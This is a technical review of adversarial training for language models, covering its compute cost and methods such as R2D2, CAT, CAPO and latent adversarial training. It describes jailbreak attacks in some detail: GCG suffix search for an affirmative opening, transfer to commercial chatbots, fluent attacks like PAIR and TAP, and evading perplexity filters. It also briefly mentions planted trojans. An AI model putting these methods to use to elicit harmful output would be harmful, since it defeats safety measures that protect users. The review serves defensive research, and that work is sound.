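# The compute cost of adversarial training for large language models, and how it limits experiments

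## Adversarial training, its inner loop, and the link to interpretability

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that are altered, during training, to make that network fail. Researchers developed it in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to a person but that a network gets wrong. In image recognition, an adversarial example is typically a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice that make the network mistake one object for another. For a large language model, it is usually a prompt with added text that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because each update to the network's weights changes which alterations work, so a new search for them has to run before the next update.

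The standard definition comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as a minimax problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The perturbation δ is a change to the input, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to one input that raises the loss most, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered input. The search for δ is the inner loop, and it accounts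 for most of the extra compute that adversarial training requires.

If the loss stays small for every perturbation in S, no allowed attack can fool the network. That guarantee depends on the search finding something close to the true worst case, and the inner problem has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended in different places but at very similar loss values, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better than a simple gradient search. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, so adversarial training needs compute for a larger network as well as for the search.

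The inner problem is harder for text because a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) keeps the minimax form but changes the set S. One option is to let S contain every string of, say, 20 tokens that an attacker could append to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 such strings, and text attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which swaps one token at a time, can try only a tiny fraction of them. The other option is to let S contain small changes to the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts its tokens. Gradient search then works much as it does on images, although the resulting vectors need not match any text a user could type. Attacks on language models also tend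 to search for a δ that makes one particular harmful reply more likely, whereas the image version searches for any error.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual search for images and embeddings is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues use this update:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x(t)) ]

In this example, a pixel starts at 0.50, the limit ε is 0.03 and the step size α is 0.01. A forward pass runs the current image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes how the loss would change with each pixel. If brightening this pixel would raise the loss, the attack adds 0.01 to it, whatever the size of the gradient, bringing it to 0.51. Every other pixel moves in the same step, up or down depending on its own gradient. Two more such steps bring the pixel to 0.53, the edge of the allowed range. A fourth would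 take it to 0.54, so the projection Π returns it to 0.53.

The weights stay fixed during these k steps. The training program then feeds the altered image to the network like an ordinary training example and updates the weights. With a single step of size ε, the procedure reduces to the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less compute. Xhonneux and colleagues apply the same signed step to token embeddings, limit the length of each token's perturbation vector, and take 10 steps per weight update.

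### Counting the compute

Researchers commonly estimate a language model's compute from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it processes, T. A forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2NT floating-point operations in total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the backward pass at about twice the forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about 6NT operations.

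The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes two gradients at each layer. The gradient with respect to the layer's inputs is passed to the layer below, and the optimiser uses the gradient with respect to the layer's weights to update them. A PGD step doesn't update the weights, so it can skip their gradients. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts 2NT for a backward pass that only has to reach the input.

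| Operation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2NT |
| Backward pass to the input only | 2NT |
| Backward pass to the input and all weights | 4NT |
| One PGD step (forward, then backward to the input) | 4NT |
| Ordinary full training step | 6NT |

The cost multiplier of adversarial training follows by arithmetic. It is the compute of one adversarial training step divided by that of an ordinary step on the same data. With k PGD steps and then one full training pass on the attacked input,

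cost multiplier = (4kNT + 6NT) / 6NT = (4k + 6) / 6

With one PGD step, an adversarial training step takes 10/6, or 1.67, times the compute of an ordinary one. With ten PGD steps, it takes 46/6, or 7.67, times as much. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 512-token training example, an ordinary step takes about 21.5 trillion operations and a ten-step adversarial one about 165 trillion. The formula assumes that training updates all the weights and uses only the adversarial loss. Methods for language models often add a loss on ordinary text to keep the model useful, which requires extra passes and raises the total.

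These are estimates. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters and the part of the attention computation that grows with context length. That part is minor unless the context is very long relative to the model's width. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the two-to-one ratio between backward and forward passes, but notes that ignoring embeddings can bias estimates for small models. These omissions affect the multiplier less than the totals, because the missing terms belong in both its numerator and its denominator.

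Many experiments save resources with LoRA adapters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique, which freezes a pretrained model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each one, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices for a rank-8 addition have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and GPU memory requirements by a factor of three.

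The saving in compute is much smaller. As He and colleagues point out, gradients must still pass through the whole frozen network to reach the adapters, so an ordinary LoRA step takes close to 4NT of compute and each PGD step takes exactly as much as before. An adversarial LoRA step therefore takes about (4k + 4)/4, or k + 1, times the compute of an ordinary LoRA step. With ten PGD steps, the multiplier is 11 for LoRA and 7.67 for full fine-tuning, each relative to its own ordinary step, even though the adversarial LoRA run uses slightly less compute in total. A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

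### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by looking at its internal activations. Their basic unit is the feature, a direction in activation space that represents a property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the familiar example of word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't list a network's features just by going through its neurons.

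Superposition is one explanation for this. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also looks like slight activity in the features it overlaps with. This rarely does harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

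One way to deal with superposition is to disentangle the features after training. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a sparse coding problem, where the goal is to find a larger set of directions, only a few of which are needed to account for any given activation. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second network, which learns to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. The other way is to train the model to have less superposition to begin with, and adversarial training is a candidate for that.

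### Why adversarial training interests interpretability researchers

Much of the interest in adversarial training for interpretability goes back to image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, and examined the layer just before the output. They started from noise or a random photograph and used gradient search to change the pixels to maximise one coordinate of that layer at a time. The resulting images usually looked meaningless for the standard network but showed recognisable patterns for the adversarially trained one, where a given coordinate produced the same concept from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the coordinate most strongly also contained that concept.

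Engstrom and colleagues explain this by invariance. Adversarial training forces the network to ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore, which pushes it towards the features people use. The evidence is mostly visual, and "feature" in their paper means a single coordinate of one layer, which is narrower than a direction in activation space. They did not measure superposition. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On the full ImageNet collection of photographs, the adversarially trained network classified 57.90% of these test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard network.

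The published settings suggest that these networks were trained adversarially from the start, which matters for any comparison with language models. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the adversarially trained network followed the same schedule as the standard one, with 110 passes through the data and a high initial learning rate of 0.1. Engstrom and colleagues don't describe adapting a finished standard model. Each update used 7 PGD steps. The formula above also applies to image networks, because it assumes only that the forward pass and the two kinds of gradient each take about the same compute. It gives a multiplier of 5.67, so the 110 passes took about as much compute as 620 ordinary ones.

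A weaker attack with one PGD step, which has a compute multiplier of 1.67, may be enough to produce most of the visible effect in images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared networks trained with 1 and 7 PGD steps on the same restricted collection. Both had features with distinct patterns that broadly matched human perception, and the features from 1-step training were only slightly less complex. This comparison again relies on looking at pictures.

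*Toy Models of Superposition* gave a reason to expect something similar elsewhere. If feature directions overlap, an attacker can disturb one feature by making small changes to many others, because each change also slightly affects that feature. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. Elhage and colleagues noted that, on this account, robust models should be easier to interpret but perform worse, because they would have to give up some features.

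Elhage and colleagues then briefly tried adversarial training as a way to reduce superposition. To keep it efficient, they used a formula to compute the best attack on a randomly chosen feature instead of searching for one, which is possible only because the networks are so simple. Superposition fell, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. They thought stronger attacks might work better, but turned to other approaches first, citing the "increased cost and complexity" of adversarial training. Later results are mixed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) again found a reduction in toy models, while *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the effect depends on the task and the size of the network.

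### Whether cheaper attacks remove the obstacle

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that adversarial training of language models takes so much compute largely because it involves searching over text. By their count, training against continuous attacks took 299 times less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that runs GCG during training. Even so, they trained only LoRA adapters on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, stored the weights at 4-bit precision to save memory, and tested robustness on only 40 prompts because, they said, the test attacks took so much compute. Two years later, He and colleagues still described the compute needed for adversarial training as prohibitive at modern scales. They attribute about two-thirds of the compute in latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden states, to 8 PGD steps.

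The two claims are compatible because they use different baselines. Continuous attacks need far less compute than GCG but still much more than ordinary training. A multiplier of 7.67 is easy to accommodate in a short fine-tune but very hard in the months-long pretraining of a frontier model.

This is a serious difficulty for interpretability, because the experiment that is feasible differs from the one that produced the image result. Engstrom and colleagues' networks learned their features during adversarial training, whereas a language model with a LoRA adapter learned most of its features in ordinary pretraining, and its pretrained weights stay frozen. If its features look no clearer after a short adversarial fine-tune, adversarial training may have no such effect on language models, or the fine-tune may have been too limited to change the pretrained features. Training a small language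 model adversarially from the first step would separate these explanations, but the result might not hold for a much larger model. Repeating the image experiment on a frontier model would require adversarial training throughout pretraining, which would take 1.67 times the usual compute with one PGD step per update and 7.67 times with ten.

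## The case for training against text attacks

The case for training against text attacks is that people attack a deployed language model by typing text into it. If users can send only text, developers should train the model on the strongest text attack available, because a substitute that needs less compute may leave gaps that a stronger search would find. The main substitute is a small change to the model's embeddings, and the changed embeddings need not match any real text. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, pointed out that public chat interfaces don't usually let users enter embeddings. A model trained against these changes could become robust to inputs that nobody can send and still be vulnerable to text attacks.

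*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes another difference: an attack on an image classifier normally has to stay close to a real photograph and preserve its meaning, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Training against small perturbations makes a network's output change more smoothly around real inputs, but training against text attacks has to limit what the model will produce, however strange the input.

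Text attacks developed on one model can also work on others. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes, short strings added to the end of a request, on openly available models and then sent them to commercial chatbots whose weights they couldn't see. Trying several suffixes per request, they got harmful replies from GPT-3.5 for 86.6% of requests, from GPT-4 for 46.9% and from Claude 2 for 2.1%. Those models are now old, but the result shows why a developer might worry about text attacks even when the weights are secret.

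A stronger search can reveal weaknesses that other attacks miss. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older text attack. Both evaluate the same number of candidates per step, but AutoPrompt chooses one position in the suffix beforehand and tests swaps only there. AutoPrompt made Llama 2 7B Chat produce an exact harmful string for 3% of the strings tested, while GCG succeeded on 57%. Two methods that search among continuous vectors and convert the result back into tokens never succeeded. A developer who had only the weaker attacks could easily have concluded that the model was secure.

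### How GCG works and what it costs

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, for example with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that starts this way usually goes on to produce the harmful content. In the default setup of Zou and colleagues, the suffix has 20 tokens and the search runs for 500 steps.

Each GCG step begins with one forward and one backward pass. The gradient estimates how much putting each vocabulary token at each position in the suffix would lower the attacker's loss. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of them at random, runs a forward pass on each altered prompt and keeps the swap with the lowest loss, so only one token changes per step.

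GCG needs the forward passes because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The gradient estimate is good enough to shortlist swaps but too unreliable to identify the best one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about a million possible single swaps, so GCG tests roughly one in 2,000 of them at each step.

In the units of the previous section, the count is:

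| Operation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Gradient (forward, then backward to the input) | 4NT |
| 512 candidate forward passes | 1,024NT |
| One GCG step | 1,028NT |
| Full attack of 500 steps | 514,000NT |
| Ordinary full training step on the same tokens | 6NT |

Finding one attack from scratch therefore takes about 86,000 times the compute of training once on the same example. Nearly all of that compute goes to the candidate passes, which Zou and colleagues call "by far the dominant computation". Other researchers who used GCG report using compute of the same order of magnitude. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses GCG to reconstruct the input behind a model's output, reports roughly 490,700 forward passes for 700 steps with 700 candidates each.

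Caching lowers the total because all 512 candidates share the request that comes before the suffix, so a program can process that part once and reuse the model's intermediate results. The saving grows with the length of the shared text. With a 20-token suffix and a 20-token target reply, caching cuts each candidate pass from 340 tokens to 40 if the shared text is 300 tokens long, but only from 55 to 40 if it is 15 tokens long. Mazeika and colleagues report a large gain in efficiency from caching on requests that come with a long passage of context.

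Generating a single test case for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, attacking 1,000 training examples would take one such GPU about two weeks. Many of those attacks would also be out of date before the training program used them.

### An early attempt without the inner loop

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) called training on attacks such as GCG "computationally infeasible" and considered large-scale adversarial training unappealing for language models in general. They estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, where one to five gradient computations can be enough. Their own experiments allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations across two models, which is consistent with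 500 steps, each with 512 candidate evaluations and one gradient evaluation per model.

As a substitute, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ordinary instructions, but a fifth of the time they trained it to refuse a harmful prompt written by a person. GCG suffixes succeeded on 96% of harmful requests both with and without this change. When they started from a model that already followed instructions and trained it for another 500 steps, the success rate was 95%.

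This is weaker evidence than it seems that training requires optimised attacks. The fine-tuned models also complied with 89% to 94% of harmful requests that had no suffix, compared with 95% for the model without the added prompts. Training that barely taught the models to refuse plain requests was unlikely to teach them to refuse disguised ones. A fairer test of human-written prompts would start from a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests.

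Jain and colleagues also tried adding a second objective that made the harmful reply less likely. The model then repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. When they reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then to 5%, it still repeated a single token for almost all prompts. Any method that trains a model to refuse has to avoid this kind of collapse, whichever attack it uses.

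### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues found a way to put GCG inside the training loop. They chose GCG because it was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, it succeeded on 32.5% of the harmful behaviours in their benchmark. PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes and revises the prompts, each succeeded on 9.3%. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on only 0.5%, though it did better than GCG against several weakly defended models.

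Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), avoids starting each attack from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of a prompt and a target reply that the attack tries to produce. An old attack is a useful starting point because the weights change only a little from one update to the next. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 8 test cases from the pool at random.
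2. Run 5 GCG steps on each one against the current model, and store the improved versions in the pool.
3. Compute an "away" loss and a "toward" loss on these 8 test cases, and a utility loss on ordinary conversations.
4. Add the three losses and update the weights.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

If p is the probability that the model gives to the harmful target reply, the away loss is −log(1 − p). It is 2.30 at p = 0.9, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 0.01 at p = 0.01. The loss approaches zero as the harmful reply becomes unlikely, so it then has little effect on the weights. The extra objective that Jain and colleagues tried instead raises the ordinary training loss, −log p, which can grow without limit. This may be part of the reason their model collapsed.

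The toward loss is −log q, where q is the probability of a fixed refusal. It trains the model to give that refusal in place of the harmful reply. The utility loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the UltraChat conversations, and it makes the model less likely to refuse everything.

Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B, a base model without safety training, for 500 updates. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, and included attacks on 4,000 examples, counting repeats. Generating 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each on one GPU, would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours before any training. R2D2 needed less compute because it ran five GCG steps per attack, which use a hundredth of the compute of the default 500.

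The saving makes the search weaker. The 4,000 attacks are spread over 180 places in the pool, so each place gets about 111 GCG steps in the whole run, and the resets throw away some of that progress. The model therefore never trains against attacks as thoroughly optimised as those an attacker with more time could prepare. This seems to have mattered less than one might expect. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against the finished model, additional steps did not bring the attacker's loss down to a low value.

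### What R2D2 achieved

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Their full results differ slightly from these figures and cover 400 harmful behaviours and many other attacks. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison for R2D2 because both models started from Mistral 7B and R2D2 builds on Zephyr's training code.

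| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 gave strong protection against GCG and against AutoPrompt, which searches similarly. It also helped a good deal against jailbreak templates, which are fluent and look nothing like GCG suffixes, so the model learned something more general than recognising strings of odd tokens. The improvement against PAIR and TAP was small.

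Some of R2D2's improvement over Zephyr has nothing to do with GCG. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers. On the test portion of the benchmark, it complied with 67.8% of harmful requests that came without any attack, compared with 15.0% for R2D2. Ordinary refusal training would have closed part of that gap. Llama 2 7B Chat is a more demanding comparison because Meta put it through several rounds of red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output and the developers train on what they find. R2D2 still did much better against GCG, which suggests that training on GCG made a difference, although the two models also differ in their base model and training data.

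In the same comparison, however, Llama 2 7B Chat resisted two other attacks, PAIR and TAP, far better than R2D2 did, and it had a lower average attack success rate across all attacks. R2D2 came third among the open models in the study, behind the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. GCG never succeeded against R2D2 on the 200 standard behaviours, which are short, self-contained requests, but it succeeded on 21% of the behaviours that came with a passage of context.

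Adversarial training moderately reduced general ability. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Mazeika and colleagues regard this as preserving general performance. All of these results come from one training run on one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Which text attack is the strongest

The R2D2 results complicate the advice to train against the strongest text attack, because which attack is strongest depends on the model. Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG because it was the best attack on Llama 2. After they trained a model against it, TAP was more than ten times as successful as GCG on that model. Following the advice would then mean adding TAP to the inner loop as well, along with the language model that writes its prompts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several different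 attacks, but each added attack requires its own search, which takes more compute.

It is also unclear whether so much of the training budget should go to GCG. Its suffixes are mostly gibberish, and a simple filter can catch them by measuring perplexity, roughly how poorly a language model predicts the text. When Jain and colleagues tested such a filter, at most 1% of GCG prompts got past it on any of five models. They then added a penalty for high perplexity to the attack, and it soon became no more effective than sending the harmful request alone. The filter also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts on average, which is too many to block outright, but a flag could still trigger a second check. For a developer with such a system, the greater threat would be fluent prompts like those of PAIR and TAP, against which R2D2 helped least.

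These problems weaken the case for training against GCG more than the case for training against text attacks in general. PAIR and TAP also produce text that a user could type, and the results show that a model can be robust to one family of attacks but vulnerable to another. Someone who favours text attacks can fairly question whether training on a continuous attack, which resembles neither family, protects against both.

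### Faster versions of GCG

A faster search would make all of this easier, and researchers have proposed many. Almost all the compute in a GCG step goes to 512 forward passes, so a search that uses much less compute has to take fewer steps, test fewer candidates or spend less compute on each candidate's pass.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a small linear map that estimates the gradient from the model's activations during the forward pass. The rest of GCG stays the same. By the count above, this removes about 2NT from a step of 1,028NT, or 0.2%. With only 16 candidates per step, the saving would be about 6%.

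Another group of changes is meant to reduce wasted steps. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to find short strings that a reward model, which scores replies during training, rates very highly or very poorly. Plain GCG tended to loop when the strings had only two to five tokens, and modifications from the earlier Faster-GCG method were especially important at those lengths. Jailbreak suffixes are longer, so they may benefit less.

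It is hard to say how much the various proposals save overall. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) note that each new variant's claimed improvement is measured on different models, with different settings and often with a different objective. Their paper, *TROPT*, presents a software framework for running text attacks under common conditions. When they compared 14 search methods on jailbreaks with equal compute, some little-used methods outperformed the current defaults. Studies that rely on standard GCG may therefore be using more compute than they need, or testing their models against weaker attacks than they could.

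Modest speed-ups would not close the gap. If a new method found equally good attacks with a tenth of the compute, each attack from scratch would still take about 8,600 times as much compute as an ordinary training step. Matching a ten-step PGD attack on embeddings, which takes 40NT, would require a nearly 13,000-fold speed-up. R2D2 reduced compute a hundredfold by reusing old attacks from a pool. A faster search could be combined with this, because the pool works with any attack that improves a prompt step by step.

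## The case for training against continuous perturbations

Developers can avoid the compute of a text search by training against continuous attacks, which change the vectors inside the model directly. These attacks can follow the gradient, so they don't need GCG's hundreds of candidate passes. Ten steps of projected gradient descent take 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for the five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on each example. Supporters argue that developers lose little by switching, because continuous attacks are at least as strong as text attacks and the robustness they produce carries over to text.

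The argument about strength starts from the fact that a prompt affects a model's output only through the embeddings and hidden states it produces. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, describe attacks on hidden states as a relaxation of attacks on inputs, meaning the same problem with fewer restrictions. Every prompt produces some hidden state, but many hidden states correspond to no prompt. If A is the set of internal states that text attacks can produce, and B is a larger set that contains A, then for any given weights

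max over A of L ≤ max over B of L

A model that keeps the loss low everywhere in B is therefore also safe against undiscovered text attacks. This argument doesn't apply to training on GCG, which covers only the attacks GCG finds and similar ones.

The inequality depends on B containing A, and none of the methods below guarantees that. They all restrict the attack, usually by limiting the size of the perturbation. Some limit is unavoidable, because when Xhonneux and colleagues removed it, their continuous attack reduced the attacker's loss to zero on every model, including the adversarially trained ones. But a GCG suffix adds 20 new tokens to a prompt rather than slightly changing the embeddings already there. The case for continuous attacks therefore rests mainly on experiments.

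### CAT: attacking the token embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues designed continuous adversarial training (CAT) to replace the GCG search in R2D2. CAT uses the signed gradient steps on token embeddings described earlier and limits the length of each token's perturbation to ε. For the three 7-billion-parameter models, ε was 0.05 or 0.075 times the average length of the model's embeddings. The attack can therefore shift every token's embedding slightly, but it can't add tokens or replace one with another.

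The search starts from a harmful request x and a harmful reply ŷ. Each step makes that reply more likely:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + α · sign(gradient of log f(ŷ | x + δ(t)))

Here f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability the model assigns to the harmful reply ŷ when the perturbation δ is added to the input x. Ten of these steps take so little compute that there is no reason to keep a pool of old attacks.

Each batch of 64 examples contains 8 harmful requests and 56 ordinary conversations from UltraChat. After attacking the 8 requests, the training program combines toward, away and utility losses, as in R2D2. It computes the toward and away losses with the perturbations still in place, and the fixed refusal is "Sorry, I can't do that". A run of 780 updates includes about 6,240 attacks, counting repeats.

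Unlike R2D2, CAT uses an away loss that minimises log p, where p is the probability of the harmful reply. This loss can fall without limit, as in the objective that Jain and colleagues tried. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the R2D2 version but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. They kept log p and added thresholds beyond which the away and toward losses have almost no further effect on the weights. For most models, the away loss levels off at −5 (a probability of about 0.7%) and the toward loss at 0.5 (about 61%).

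### CAPO: training without ordinary conversations

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) uses the same attack but no utility data. It adapts identity preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one reply to another without moving too far from a reference model. The reference here is the model before adversarial training. CAPO measures how far the preference has shifted:

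h = log [ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log [ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

In this formula, y is the refusal, ŷ is the harmful reply, f is the model in training and f₀ is the original model, used as the reference. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where the researcher chooses β. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's is then e² (about 7.4) times as high for the model in training under attack as for the original model without an attack.

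Because the loss is a square, it rises again if h goes past the target. Making refusals ever more likely therefore doesn't keep lowering the loss, which is why CAPO can train without ordinary conversations. A smaller β sets a higher target and produces a more robust but less useful model. The reference model always receives the unattacked prompt, because attacking that prompt too made training unstable.

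### How robust and useful the trained models were

Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five chat models and CAPO to the two smallest. The first three columns of figures give each attack's success rate on 40 test requests, so one request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. MT-Bench, the conversation test used for R2D2, is scored out of ten.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
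| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 |
| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 |
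| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 |

The GCG column is the best evidence for continuous training. None of these models was trained on GCG suffixes, yet GCG's success rate fell on all five. AutoDAN, whose prompts are fluent, succeeded at most 5% of the time after training. An adaptive attack that had succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini never succeeded against the CAT or CAPO version. PAIR is the exception, since CAT barely reduced its success rate on Mistral and didn't reduce it at all on Phi-3-Mini.

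Zephyr with CAT is again the natural comparison for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues found that GCG and AutoDAN never succeeded against R2D2. PAIR succeeded against it 60% of the time according to their full results, or 40% according to their summary, compared with 10% for Zephyr with CAT. On this evidence, CAT protects slightly less well than R2D2 against GCG, which R2D2 trains on, but much better against PAIR, which neither method trains on.

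The comparison also depends on how often each model refuses harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them, while Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all. The difference was much smaller on 5,700 multiple-choice questions asked as chat messages, of which Zephyr with CAT refused 217, R2D2 refused 308, and the original Zephyr refused none. CAT also lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74, so the claim that CAT preserves usefulness is somewhat overstated for this model.

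A control experiment shows that the robustness comes from the attacks used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the same preference loss but without attacks, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. An alternative preference method without attacks did no better.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the continuous attack could replace GCG when testing models. This is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.99 would usually be, because the p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma.

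### One attack step instead of ten

The inner loop may work with fewer than ten steps. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with CAPO using a single step of size ε. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% with ten steps. The difference is four requests out of 40, too few to show that one step works better, but there is no sign that it works worse.

The one-step model lost slightly more general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. It lost 4.6 points instead of 2.6 on the easier of two sets of school science questions, and 5.0 instead of 4.4 on the harder set. Xhonneux and colleagues hadn't retuned the other settings for one-step training and thought doing so might narrow the gap.

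This small experiment matters because the number of steps largely determines the multiplier. By the earlier formula for LoRA adapters, going from ten steps to one lowers the multiplier from 11 to 2. But the experiment covered only one 2-billion-parameter model and one attack. A model trained against a weak search can also look robust during training when it has only learned to resist that search, so a larger study would need to test one-step models against PAIR and other attacks.

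### LAT: attacking hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the embeddings to the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Casper and colleagues expected this to help with failures that developers don't know about. Deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small perturbation there might cause a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows a prompt that would cause it. Their main example is the trojan, a behaviour that is planted through altered training data and appears only in response to a particular trigger.

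Casper and colleagues perturb hidden states to prepare the model for unfamiliar inputs, not to defend against an attacker who can edit those states. They clip each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch, which makes the attack less likely to produce states unlike any in normal use.

They perturbed layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa, a text classifier. They chose layers by trying several, and a fairly early one worked best in these language models. The attack was untargeted, meaning it raised the loss on the correct output without aiming for any particular wrong one.

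Casper and colleagues compared LAT with training on random perturbations of the same size and with ordinary adversarial training, which for text meant attacking the embeddings. They scored each method by plotting its best combinations of normal performance and robustness and measuring the area under the curve. For image models tested on unfamiliar attacks, LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but for text classification the advantage was only 1.1%. This suggests that moving the attack deeper into the network helps much less in language models than in image models.

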